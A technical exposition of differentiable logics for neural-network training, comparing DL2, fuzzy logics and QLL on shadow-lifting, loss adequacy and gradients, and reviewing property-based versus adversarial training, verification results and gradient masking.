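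QLL defines implication as b − a, where a is the value of the premise and b is the value of the conclusion, so an implication holds when its conclusion is at least as true as its premise. This can differ from ordinary implication. If the premise has the value −5 and the conclusion −1, both are satisfied, but the implication has a loss of 4. This problem does not arise in the formulas that Flinkow and colleagues trained on, which use implication either to compare scores or with a class label as the premise. A label has the value 0 for the true class and infinity for every other class, and for these values the rule agrees with ordinary implication.

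### One formula in three logics

Suppose a controller has two outputs, u and v, and must satisfy "u ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1". At the current input, u = 3 and v = 2, so it violates both parts. The next table shows how DL2, Gödel logic and QLL with p = 1 translate the formula.

| | DL2 | Gödel | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of u ≤ 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Value of v ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Value of the "and" | 2 + 1 = 3 | min(0.50, 0.67) = 0.50 | log(e² + e¹) = 2.31 |
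| Loss | 3 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 2.31 |
| Gradient of the loss for u | 1 | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the loss for v | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

In Gödel logic, the loss has no gradient with respect to v. The minimum depends only on the worse part, so v could fall to 1.9 or rise to 2.1 without changing the loss.

If training could adjust u and v directly, this would only slow it down, because it would lower u from 3 to 2 before adjusting both. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and most parameters affect both outputs. An update might lower u by 0.1 and raise v by 0.3. The Gödel loss would then fall from 0.50 to 0.49, so the update would count as progress, but the DL2 loss would rise from 3 to 3.2 and the QLL loss from 2.31 to 2.34.

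DL2 gives both violations the same weight, regardless of size. QLL weights them by the softmax of p times the violations, so the larger violation gets more weight. At p = 5, the gradient for v is only 0.007. A large p therefore brings back much of the problem that the smooth version was meant to solve.

### Three properties that no "and" can combine

Varnai and Dimarogonas call this problem shadowing, because the worst part hides the others from the learning algorithm. They looked for an "and" without it, and found that this conflicts with two ordinary laws of logic. The conflict involves three properties:

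- An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A. Writing a requirement twice then changes nothing.
- It is associative if "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)". The placement of brackets then changes nothing.
- It is shadow-lifting if, whenever all the parts have the same non-zero value, making any one of them slightly more true makes the whole more true. In symbols, the partial derivative for each part is positive at that point.

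No "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Varnai and Dimarogonas argue this from an example with three parts. An idempotent and associative "and" can drop duplicates, so the values 1, 1, 1 + ε and the values 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε both reduce to 1, 1 + ε and get the same score. Shadow-lifting requires the second set to score higher, because one of its values is higher and the other two are the same.

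Another short proof uses derivatives. Let F(a, b) be the "and" of two parts, where higher values are more true, and let d be the partial derivative of F with respect to b at (1, 1). Shadow-lifting means that d is positive.

1. For a small ε, F(1, 1 + ε) is about 1 + dε.
2. Applying F again with 1 as the other part gives F(1, F(1, 1 + ε)), which is about 1 + d²ε.
3. By associativity, this equals F(F(1, 1), 1 + ε). By idempotence, F(1, 1) = 1, so it equals F(1, 1 + ε).
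4. Therefore d² = d, and since d is positive, d = 1. The same argument gives a derivative of 1 for the first part.
5. Raising both parts by ε must then raise the result by about 2ε. But idempotence requires F(1 + ε, 1 + ε) = 1 + ε, which is a contradiction.

Some later papers, including the 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, state the theorem without idempotence. That version is false, because DL2's sum is both associative and shadow-lifting. The table shows which properties each logic lacks.

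| "And" of | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| STL variant | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | no | yes | yes |

If "and" is not idempotent, repeating a requirement changes the loss. In DL2, stating a requirement twice doubles its loss, while in QLL it adds (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5. Where "and" is not associative, the placement of brackets also affects training. In the STL variant, joining three equal parts A, B and C at once gives each a derivative of 1/3, but joining B and C first and then adding A gives A a derivative of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. The STL variant therefore defines "and" for any number of parts at once.

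Shadow-lifting is also limited, because it applies only where all the parts are equal. Elsewhere, the STL variant can increase the loss when one part improves. Take ν = 5, a setting that Flinkow and colleagues used, and two parts with values −1 and −0.5. The "and" of these values is −0.970. If the second part improves to −0.4, the "and" falls to −0.979, so the loss goes up. QLL avoids this problem because its smooth max has positive derivatives everywhere.

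Varnai and Dimarogonas prove a related limit. They call an "and" sound if it is positive or zero exactly when every part is, and they show that no sound "and" can be both idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one part is exactly 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because it changes sign when the first part does. Starting from the point where both parts are 0, raising either part alone therefore leaves the result at 0. If the "and" were smooth there, raising both parts to a small ε would leave the result much closer to 0 than ε, but idempotence requires it to equal ε. The STL variant is sound and idempotent but not smooth everywhere. QLL is smooth everywhere at any finite p, but is neither sound nor idempotent.

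### Other places where the gradient vanishes

Some rules for "and" can give a zero gradient for every part at once. In Łukasiewicz logic, parts with truths of 0.4 and 0.5 give max(0, 0.4 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, and a small change to either leaves the result at 0. The problem gets worse with more parts. An "and" of ten comparisons has a nonzero gradient only if their average truth is above 0.9, so the gradient is zero when the network is doing badly and most needs training.

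In product logic, the derivative of an "and" with respect to each part is the product of the other parts' truth values. This is 0.1 for two parts with truth values of 0.1, and about 0.002 for ten parts with truth values of 0.5. Taking the negative logarithm would avoid these small derivatives by turning the product into a sum, as in DL2's "and".

A gradient can also vanish where the network satisfies the formula. The parameter update doesn't need a gradient there, but the search for violations can stall without one, as it probably did with the Gödel loss on MNIST. DL2 has the same weakness. If v = 0.5 and the limit is 1, its loss is 0 and stays 0 until v passes 1. QLL's loss is −0.5 at the same point and rises steadily with v, so the search still has a gradient to follow.

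It is hard to tell from the experiments how much each of these effects matters. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues compared several versions of "and" on pictures of German traffic signs. The constraint required the total probability of each group of similar signs to be close to 0 or close to 1. An ordinary network satisfied it on 50.0% of pictures. Training with Gödel's minimum raised this to 74.2%, compared with 77.3% for DL2, 77.6% for the product rule and 78.4% for the Łukasiewicz rule. Shadowing therefore lowered the rate by at most a few percentage points here, and the best result came from a rule without shadow-lifting. They tested only pictures from the data set and did not search for violations.

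The fuzzy logics did much worse than QLL in the 2026 experiments, which did include a search. Flinkow and colleagues take this as support for shadow-lifting, but they add that the range of values may also be responsible. Product logic is shadow-lifting, yet it had no more success than Gödel logic on classification robustness. Another property they tested is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or", so the only difference between DL2 and the signed logics here is that DL2 cuts the comparison off at zero. A verifier proved this property for 93.4% of the MNIST images it checked when the network was trained with either signed logic, and for 24.2% when it was trained with DL2. This suggests that a gradient at satisfied points matters at least as much as shadow-lifting.

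### What a low loss proves

Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds, but their theorem applies only to the inputs at which the training program computes the loss. It does not cover the other inputs in the region, or small nonzero losses such as 0.01.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that in practice the loss is never exactly zero. This is too strong for a single input, since max(x − y, 0) is exactly zero whenever x ≤ y. But the average over a training set will seldom reach zero, and DL2's theorem does not explain why lowering the loss from 3 to 2 should be an improvement.

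The meaning of a small DL2 loss depends on the formula. If an "and" has a loss of 0.0001, no part is violated by more than 0.0001. If an "or" of two parts has the same loss, both can be violated by 0.01, because the loss is the product of their violations. In an "or" of ten parts with that loss, each can be violated by almost 0.4.

Flinkow and colleagues prove that a QLL formula holds if and only if its loss is at most 0, but only for the hard version of the logic, which uses the exact max and min. Training uses the smooth version. The smooth "and" is never below the max, and for n parts it exceeds the max by at most (log n)/p. If a formula contains only comparisons joined by "and", a smooth loss of 0 or less therefore proves that all of them hold. The smooth "or" lies below the min, so its loss can be negative even when every part is false. Take "u ≤ 1 or v ≤ 1" with u = v = 1.1 and p =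 5. Both parts are violated by 0.1, but the smooth loss is 0.1 − 0.139 = −0.039. A program that checked only the sign of this loss would accept a formula that the network violates. Flinkow and colleagues list the lack of proven bounds relating the smooth loss to actual satisfaction as a limitation of their work.

The adequacy theorem of 2026 gives a logical meaning to every value of the loss. To prove it, Capucci and colleagues changed the notion of proof. Ordinarily a statement either has a proof or has none. In their system each proof has a number, its validity, which is calculated from the numbers attached to the axioms it starts from. The provability of a statement is the highest validity that any proof of it can reach. For example, at p = 1 the simplest proof that "A or A" implies A has a validity of 1/2, because it combines two steps of validity 1 and the rule for "or" gives 1/(1 +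 1), so idempotence fails in the proofs as well as in the numbers.

The network's outputs at an input x enter this system as axioms. The theorem then states that, for every formula and every p,

e^(−loss) = provability

A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, and the loss of 2.31 in the controller example corresponds to a provability of 0.10. Lowering the loss by 1 multiplies the provability by 2.7, whatever the starting loss, so minimising the loss is useful even when it never reaches zero.

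The theorem proves less than its name may suggest. Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula as e^(−loss), so part of the result is true by definition. The new part is that a system of proof rules leads to the same number. Neither part guarantees that a formula with a low smooth loss is true in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example, both sides of the "or" are false, but the loss of −0.039 corresponds to a provability of 1.04.

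The theorem is also limited to propositional formulas, which combine a finite number of statements. It covers "the true class scores at least as high as each of the ten classes", which is an "and" with ten parts, but not "for all x in the ball", because the ball contains infinitely many inputs. The theorem therefore applies to each input separately, and PGD still has to find the worst one. If PGD misses it, the theorem gives the exact provability of the formula at a different input. Capucci and colleagues plan to extend the logic with a smooth "for all" that integrates over a region.

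### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical claims about these logics are easy to get slightly wrong, and researchers have begun to check them with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) encoded DL2, the STL variant and four fuzzy logics in the proof assistant Rocq and proved which laws each logic obeys.

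The work exposed errors in published proofs. Some were in the group's own earlier paper, where the fuzzy rule for comparisons could give values outside the intended range of 0 to 1. The original proof that the STL variant is shadow-lifting also skipped some cases and omitted the need for L'Hôpital's rule, which is used to find the limit of a fraction whose top and bottom both approach zero. Affeldt and colleagues completed the proof and contributed a general version of the rule to Rocq's mathematical library. They have not yet formalised their proofs that some logics lack shadow-lifting.

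Janis Bailitis has since also formalised QLL in Rocq, according to Capucci and colleagues. All these proofs cover the mathematical rules but not the Python programs that compute the losses during training. A coding mistake or rounding error in those programs could still produce a different number.

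## Training against a specification, compared with adversarial training

A logical loss measures how badly a network violates a condition at one input. Training a network to satisfy "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))" also requires searching for the worst input that satisfies P and keeping the network accurate while the violations shrink.

### The combined objective

Flinkow et al. put these parts into one objective:

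min over θ of E [ λ · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − λ) · max over x′ in H of ⟦Q⟧(x, x′, y) ]

L is the prediction loss at the data point x with target y. H is the region where P holds, and ⟦Q⟧ is the logical loss of Q at an input x′ in that region. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In each training step, the program:

1. draws a batch of data points, each with its region H;
2. runs a modified Auto-PGD inside each region to find the x′ with the highest logical loss;
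3. computes the prediction loss at x and the logical loss at x′;
4. updates the parameters using the weighted sum.

H is a hyper-rectangle, which can surround a data point or be one fixed part of the input space that applies to the whole data set. P may combine several limits. Joining two boxes with "and" gives their intersection, which is also a box, but joining them with "or" gives their union, which usually isn't, so a search has to treat the two boxes separately. The network f may appear in Q but not in P.

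The weight λ is difficult to set by hand because the two losses have unrelated scales. If the prediction loss has a gradient of length 0.1 and the logical loss has one of length 10, the prediction loss barely affects the update at λ = 0.5. Flinkow et al. use GradNorm, an algorithm developed for networks that learn several tasks at once. It learns the weights during training and penalises them when either loss has too large or too small a gradient, so that both losses fall at similar rates. The user still sets one number, which controls how strongly GradNorm evens out these rates. In 2026, Flinkow et al. used a simpler rule in their experiments, setting the weight of the logical loss in proportion to the ratio of the two gradient lengths.

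Balancing the losses does not guarantee that the network satisfies Q. Training can converge to a network that still violates Q slightly, because removing the violation would raise the prediction loss more than it would lower the loss for violating Q.

### A worked example: ACAS Xu property 2

ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and score five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The highest score marks the worst advisory. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score when the intruder is far away and much slower.

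The premise gives this box:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,947.691 ft | largest allowed value |
| Angle to the intruder | smallest allowed value | largest allowed value |
| Intruder's heading | smallest allowed value | largest allowed value |
| Own speed | 1,145 ft/s | largest allowed value |
| Intruder's speed | smallest allowed value | 60 ft/s |

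In their paper, Flinkow et al. list 60 ft/s as a lower limit on intruder speed. A program with this limit would train on intruders faster than 60 ft/s and leave out the slow ones that the property is about, and the training loss would not reveal the mistake.

The condition on the outputs is a four-way "or": "clear of conflict" must score lower than "weak left", or lower than "weak right", and so on. Suppose that at some input in the box it scores higher than all four, by 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. DL2 multiplies the violations in an "or", so the loss is

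0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.004

The derivative of the loss with respect to each violation is the product of the other three, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.008 and 0.04. Lowering the "clear of conflict" score reduces all four violations together, so these derivatives add up, but the total is 0.078, compared with 1 for a single comparison. If training shrinks every violation to a tenth of its size, the total drops to 0.000078. The gradient therefore shrinks as the network gets close to satisfying the property.

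This does little harm to the search, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but it affects the parameter update more. GradNorm can raise the weight of the whole logical loss, but it cannot correct the imbalance between inputs. An input with four violations of 1 has a derivative of 4 for the same score, about fifty times as large, so the inputs furthest from satisfying the property mostly determine the update.

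QLL's smooth "or" avoids this problem. Its derivative for the "clear of conflict" score is 1 whenever all four comparisons enter the formula, no matter how small the violations are. But at p = 1 its loss here is −1.10, which looks like satisfaction even though all four comparisons are false.

The example also shows why an engineer might prefer a formula to a label. The formula excludes one bad outcome and allows any of the others, whereas labeling would require specifying one correct advisory for every situation.

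### Point-by-point comparison

| | Adversarial training | Property-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Region | an ε-ball around each data point | a box with separate limits for each input, around a data point or fixed |
| Output condition | the true class should be probable | any formula that the logic can translate |
| Use of the label | always | only if the formula mentions it |
| Balance of losses | usually one loss, at the worst input found | a prediction loss at the data point and a logical loss at the worst input found |
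| Meaning of a low loss | the true class is probable at the input found | depends on the logic and the formula, and applies only to the input found |

Adversarial training fits the general scheme. If H is the ε-ball, λ is 0 and cross-entropy replaces the logical loss, the combined objective becomes the min–max objective of Mądry and colleagues. Affeldt and colleagues describe property-guided training in the same terms, as a search for the worst input that satisfies P, followed by an update that lowers the loss there. Searching for inputs that break a rule is older than DL2. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), describes 2018 work by Minervini and Riedel on networks that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They searched for sentence pairs on which the networks broke rules such as "if A contradicts B, then B contradicts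 A".

DL2 cannot translate classification robustness as it is usually written, because the formula contains an arg max. If an engineer rewrites the condition as a list of comparisons between classes, DL2 gives a different loss from the one in adversarial training. Suppose the true class scores 2.01 and the only other class scores 2.00. The DL2 loss is 0, so training stops, but the cross-entropy is 0.69, so adversarial training keeps increasing the gap. QLL's loss at p = 1 is the cross-entropy, so training with it also keeps increasing the gap.

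Whether a robustness loss should use the label is disputed. Casadio and colleagues argue that it should compare the network's output at x′ with its output at x, not with the true class. If the logical loss uses the true class, it also rewards accuracy, so the weights no longer reflect how much the engineer values each goal. It would also penalise a network for lacking robustness when its output is stable but wrong. Their argument suits standard robustness, but an engineer who wants the right answer throughout the ball has good reason to use the label in both losses.

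The balance of losses matters in practice because property-based training keeps a loss on the unchanged data as one of its two terms, while plain adversarial training trains only on the changed inputs. TRADES also has two terms.

A rule that concerns only the outputs at a single input, such as "every shark is a fish", needs neither method. A final layer can enforce it at every input by raising the probability of "fish" to at least that of "shark". Giunchiglia and colleagues review several networks with such guarantees. This kind of layer cannot provide robustness, because a small change to the image could still change both probabilities together.

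### Seven training methods on the same data

Casadio and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two methods. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing, and a reduced set of German traffic signs with 12,660 training images in ten classes. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and ten output scores limited to between −100 and 100. Only the training differed:

- Baseline training used cross-entropy alone.
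- Data augmentation added two changed copies of each image, from within a distance of 0.1. One version drew them at random and another used FGSM.
- Adversarial training used the cross-entropy at the worst input that PGD found.
- Constraint training added a DL2 loss for standard, strong classification or Lipschitz robustness, also with PGD. The prediction loss had a fixed weight of 1 and the DL2 loss a fixed weight of 0.2.

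Constraint training used ε = 0.1 and δ = 10 for standard robustness, a score threshold of 0.52 for strong classification robustness, and L = 10 for Lipschitz robustness. Accuracy on unchanged test images was as follows.

| Training | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Strong classification robustness | 88.1% | 91.9% |
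| Standard robustness | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Augmentation with FGSM copies | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Augmentation with random copies | 88.6% | 92.8% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on clothing and 8.9 points on traffic signs, while no constraint loss lowered it by more than 1.6 points. This doesn't show that logical losses inherently reduce accuracy less, because the constraint-trained networks kept the full loss on unchanged images and gave the robustness term a fifth as much weight, whereas adversarial training included no loss on unchanged images.

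The order reversed under attack: adversarial training gave the best defence against attacks on standard robustness and on strong classification robustness, followed by training for Lipschitz robustness. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness. Almost every network failed against attacks on Lipschitz robustness, and only the one trained for that property on clothing images resisted them to some degree.

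Data augmentation made these small networks less robust than the baseline. When Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation improved on the baseline, but less than the methods that search for violations did.

For the proofs, they trained smaller networks with 30 hidden units and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from each data set. The columns show the property used in training, and the rows show the property that Marabou checked.

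| Property checked | Baseline | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing: standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Clothing: Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Signs: classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Signs: standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
| Signs: Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

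Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for a stronger property to prove a weaker one, because training for Lipschitz robustness produced far more proofs of standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. But the two settings were not equally strict. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness limits how far the output can move to 10 × 0.1 = 1 anywhere in the ball. The standard robustness loss allowed a movement of δ = 10, and the verifier checked the same limit. The Lipschitz network therefore trained on a limit at least ten times tighter than the one it had to meet. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 would show whether the Lipschitz form adds anything, but the study did not include one.

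The figures for classification robustness are probably low because standard robustness at δ = 10 does little to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If each score can move by up to 10, the true class is certain to keep the highest score only when it leads by more than 20. The threshold of 0.52 guarantees even less, because on raw scores the true class can pass it without having the highest score.

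A more serious gap is that the verifier was never run on an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training did best under most attacks, so the verifier might have found many proofs for those networks too. The table shows that a logical loss can make a network much easier to verify than ordinary training does, but not that it does better than adversarial training.

### Results with the combined objective

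Later experiments used Auto-PGD to search for violations of standard robustness and GradNorm to balance the losses. In the next table, the first group of results comes from Flinkow et al. and the other two groups come from the 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues.

| Data and property | Training | Accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05 | Ordinary | 99.3% | 0.5% |
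| | DL2 | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Digits, ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| | DL2 | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Clothing, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 | Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| | DL2 | 79.2% | 58.1% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 75.2% | 86.9% |

Networks trained with either kind of logic withstood most attacks, while ordinarily trained networks had almost no resistance, but both logics lowered accuracy. DL2 kept more accuracy in all three cases, while the fuzzy logic gave much higher security in two of them. These experiments compare the logics with ordinary training and with each other, but not with adversarial training.

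### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues based the controller problem on a gliding drone that could serve as a weather sensor. The drone is a few centimetres across, is shaped like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by shifting its centre of mass. The controller reads the drone's two velocities, pitch angle, rate of change of pitch, and x and y positions, and is meant to keep the drone on the line y = −x as it descends. The training data came from a conventional controller in nine simulated flights of 24 control steps each, so the network had only 216 examples to imitate.

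Flinkow et al. trained separate networks, each with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, for four properties. The controller's output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193.

1. If the drone is far above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which makes it pitch down.
2. If the drone is close to the line at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If the drone is just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187, which makes it pitch up.
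4. If the drone is close to the line, the output satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3.

The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error as a share of the output range, and the shares of random inputs and of attacks for which the property held.

| Property | Training | Prediction error | Random inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 96.9% | 34.4% |
| | DL2 | 5.5% | 100% | 98.4% |
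| | Fuzzy logic | 5.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 2 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 23.4% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 8.6% | 100% | 95.3% |
| | Fuzzy logics | 9.0–9.4% | 100% | 82.8–85.9% |
| 3 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 10.2% | 100% | 95.3% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 9.7% | 100% | 92.2% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 57.8% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 15.4% | 100% | 71.9% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 18.0% | 100% | 93.8% |

Training against the properties worked, but it roughly doubled the error for the first property and multiplied it by five or six for the fourth. The error matters because a controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all four properties but cannot steer. Every rate is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test set of about 64 points, so small differences between the logics mean little. The gap between DL2 and the fuzzy logic on the third property, for example, would be two test points.

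Boxes also fit this problem badly because whether the drone is above the line depends on x and y together, and a box can only limit each separately. Flinkow et al. therefore take x from the data point and use it to limit y. For a data point at x = 30, "far above the line" becomes y ≥ −28. As printed, the definition puts no limit on the new input's x, so the box also contains x = 5, y = −20. At that position the drone is 15 metres below the line, but the property still requires the controller to pitch it down.

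All four properties describe single outputs of the controller, but an engineer wants a property of the whole flight. Kessler and colleagues state this property as a requirement that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a small distance of the line and stays there. Neither of the verification tools they used could handle it, because one does not support unlimited time and the other does not support the equations of motion. They judged that robust training improved their controllers but was limited in scope and usefulness.

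### Groups of traffic signs

A rule about groups of classes can limit how serious a network's mistakes are. In 2024 Flinkow and colleagues returned to their rule for German traffic signs, this time adding a search for violations. The rule covers six groups, including speed limits, danger signs and mandatory signs. It requires each group's total probability to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98 for every image within ε = 16/255. The aim is for a network that is uncertain about a 100 km/h sign to divide its probability among speed limits, rather than between a speed limit and a stop sign.

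When attacked, an ordinary network satisfied the rule on 63.6% of images. Training raised this to 88.6% with DL2 and to between 92.8% and 94.2% with four fuzzy logics. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points from 98.7%. The small drop makes sense because a network that classifies a sign correctly and with high confidence already satisfies the rule.

The rule doesn't mention the true class, so a network could satisfy it at a single input by confidently classifying a speed limit sign as a stop sign. Requiring the rule to hold for all images in the ball makes it much stronger. A group's total probability changes continuously as the image changes, so it cannot go from 0.98 to 0.02 without passing through the forbidden values in between. If the rule holds throughout the ball and the network puts the original image in the right group, it must put every image in the ball in that group. An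 attack that finds no violation doesn't prove that the rule holds at every point, which this argument requires.

### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so if the premise concerns the network's outputs, training can satisfy the rule without teaching the network what the engineer intended. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this a constraint satisfaction shortcut, in which a network trained on "if A then B" learns to always output "not A" and never learns B.

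Flinkow and colleagues measured how often this happens. One of their rules for handwritten digits is meant to make a network more likely to confuse a 4 with another even digit than with an odd one. If the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the true one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The same requirement applies with "even" and "odd" swapped.

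With the Reichenbach rule for implication, the network withstood 99.9% of attacks and kept an accuracy of 91.1%, close to the ordinary network's 91.4%. But at every input tested, the premise about even digits was true and the premise about odd digits was false. Under these conditions, the network can satisfy the rule for a 7 only by giving the even digits at least 75% of the probability. It can still answer correctly if it gives 25% to the 7 and 15% to each of the five even digits, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

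Gödel logic led to a different shortcut. Each premise was false about 95% of the time, so both were false for at least 89% of inputs. The network must have split its probability almost evenly between even and odd digits, giving each group 40% to 60%.

Accuracy falls when each rule's premise concerns a single class. On CIFAR-10, Flinkow and colleagues used ten rules such as "if 'cat' has a probability of at least 0.1, then 'dog' is at least as probable as 'frog'".

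| Training | Accuracy | Random inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 61.7% |
| Gödel | 58.9% | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Reichenbach | 13.1% | 99.9% | 13.3% |

The Łukasiewicz network satisfied the rules almost perfectly but classified images little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues explain that such networks lower the probability of "cat" even when the picture shows a cat. Ten probabilities that add up to one cannot all be below 0.1, so the network can't avoid every rule this way, but it can favour a few classes whose rules are easy to satisfy. The Gödel row shows a separate problem, which is that attacks broke the rules only 14% of the time, less often than random inputs did (35%).

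The shortcut paper describes the problem as most serious when rules provide most of the supervision and few examples have labels, but it occurred here even though every CIFAR-10 image was labelled. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) changes the loss by turning each rule into a target distribution, designed so that training largely avoids these empty solutions. People still have to write good rules. A simpler remedy is to put the label, which training cannot change, in the premise, as in "if the picture is labelled 'cat', then 'dog' is at least as probable as 'frog'". Whatever the remedy, engineers should report how often each premise was true.

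Premises about inputs do not create this loophole. In ACAS Xu property 2, for example, the network cannot change the intruder's distance or speed. But if no input satisfies P, every network satisfies the specification trivially. As printed, the drone's third property has this problem. It defines "moving fast" as a velocity of at most −0.3 m/s, but the stated range for that velocity is 0.97 to 3.49 m/s. The ordinary network violated the property on every test, so the experiment must have used different limits.

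### Attacks on rules about concepts

A rule about traffic signs might mention colour and shape, which a classifier does not output. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed attacks on rules such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and expected the resulting images to be especially useful for retraining. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the full study, *Attack logics, not outputs*.

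Their method attaches a linear detector for each concept to one of the network's inner layers. Fuzzy logic combines the detectors' outputs with the class outputs into a truth value for the rule, and PGD changes the image to make the rule false. The attack can succeed without changing the class. For example, if the rule is "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", the attack can produce an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign but in which the detector no longer detects an octagon. A standard attack is the special case in which the rule has no concepts and only requires the true class.

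Dankworth and colleagues retrained five types of network on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images. They also made a biased set of traffic-sign images by adding a small square to each one, coloured according to its class, so that a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over five runs. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, and the best possible score is 1.

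| Network | Biased set: before retraining | Biased set: PGD | Biased set: concept attacks | PGD images of normal signs: PGD | PGD images of normal signs: concept attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.689 |
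| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.938 |

In Dankworth and colleagues' experiments, retraining on either concept attacks or PGD attacks removed most of the bias. The extra gain from concept attacks was at most 0.02, and it was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for the vision transformer. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that concept attacks remove bias better than PGD. Concept attacks nearly matched PGD's robustness on two networks and fell well behind on the other three, although the paper concludes that their robustness is competitive.

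All these scores probably overstate robustness. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the 8/255 common for colour photographs. A score of 0.94 would be extraordinary if attacks of that size had been generated against the retrained networks. The test images more likely came from attacks on the original networks.

The same team applied the method to a language model that detects security flaws in code, with rules about concepts such as unchecked memory allocation. Retraining on standard attacks lowered its F1 score from 0.569 to 0.423. Retraining on concept attacks gave 0.587, which is within the normal variation of the original score.

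Concept rules can also hold because their premises are false. Dankworth and colleagues kept the detectors fixed while they retrained the networks, and some detectors stopped working. In VGG-16, the F1 score of the detector for the number 120 on speed signs fell from 0.64 to 0.00, both after PGD retraining and after concept attacks. A rule that begins "if the sign shows 120" then holds for almost every image, because the detector almost never finds the number.

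## Checking the trained network: attacks and formal verification

An engineer can check a trained network by attacking it or by running a verifier on it. Attacks work on networks of almost any size, but they can only show that violations exist. A verifier can also prove that none exist, if it finishes in time. In one experiment, an attack found no violations, but a verifier run on the same network found them around more than half of the images.

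### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss. If a network has violations but its gradients don't lead to them, the attack fails and the network looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But changing a pixel by 0.1 still changes its rounded value by 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the defence therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who computes the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then applies the change to the original image.

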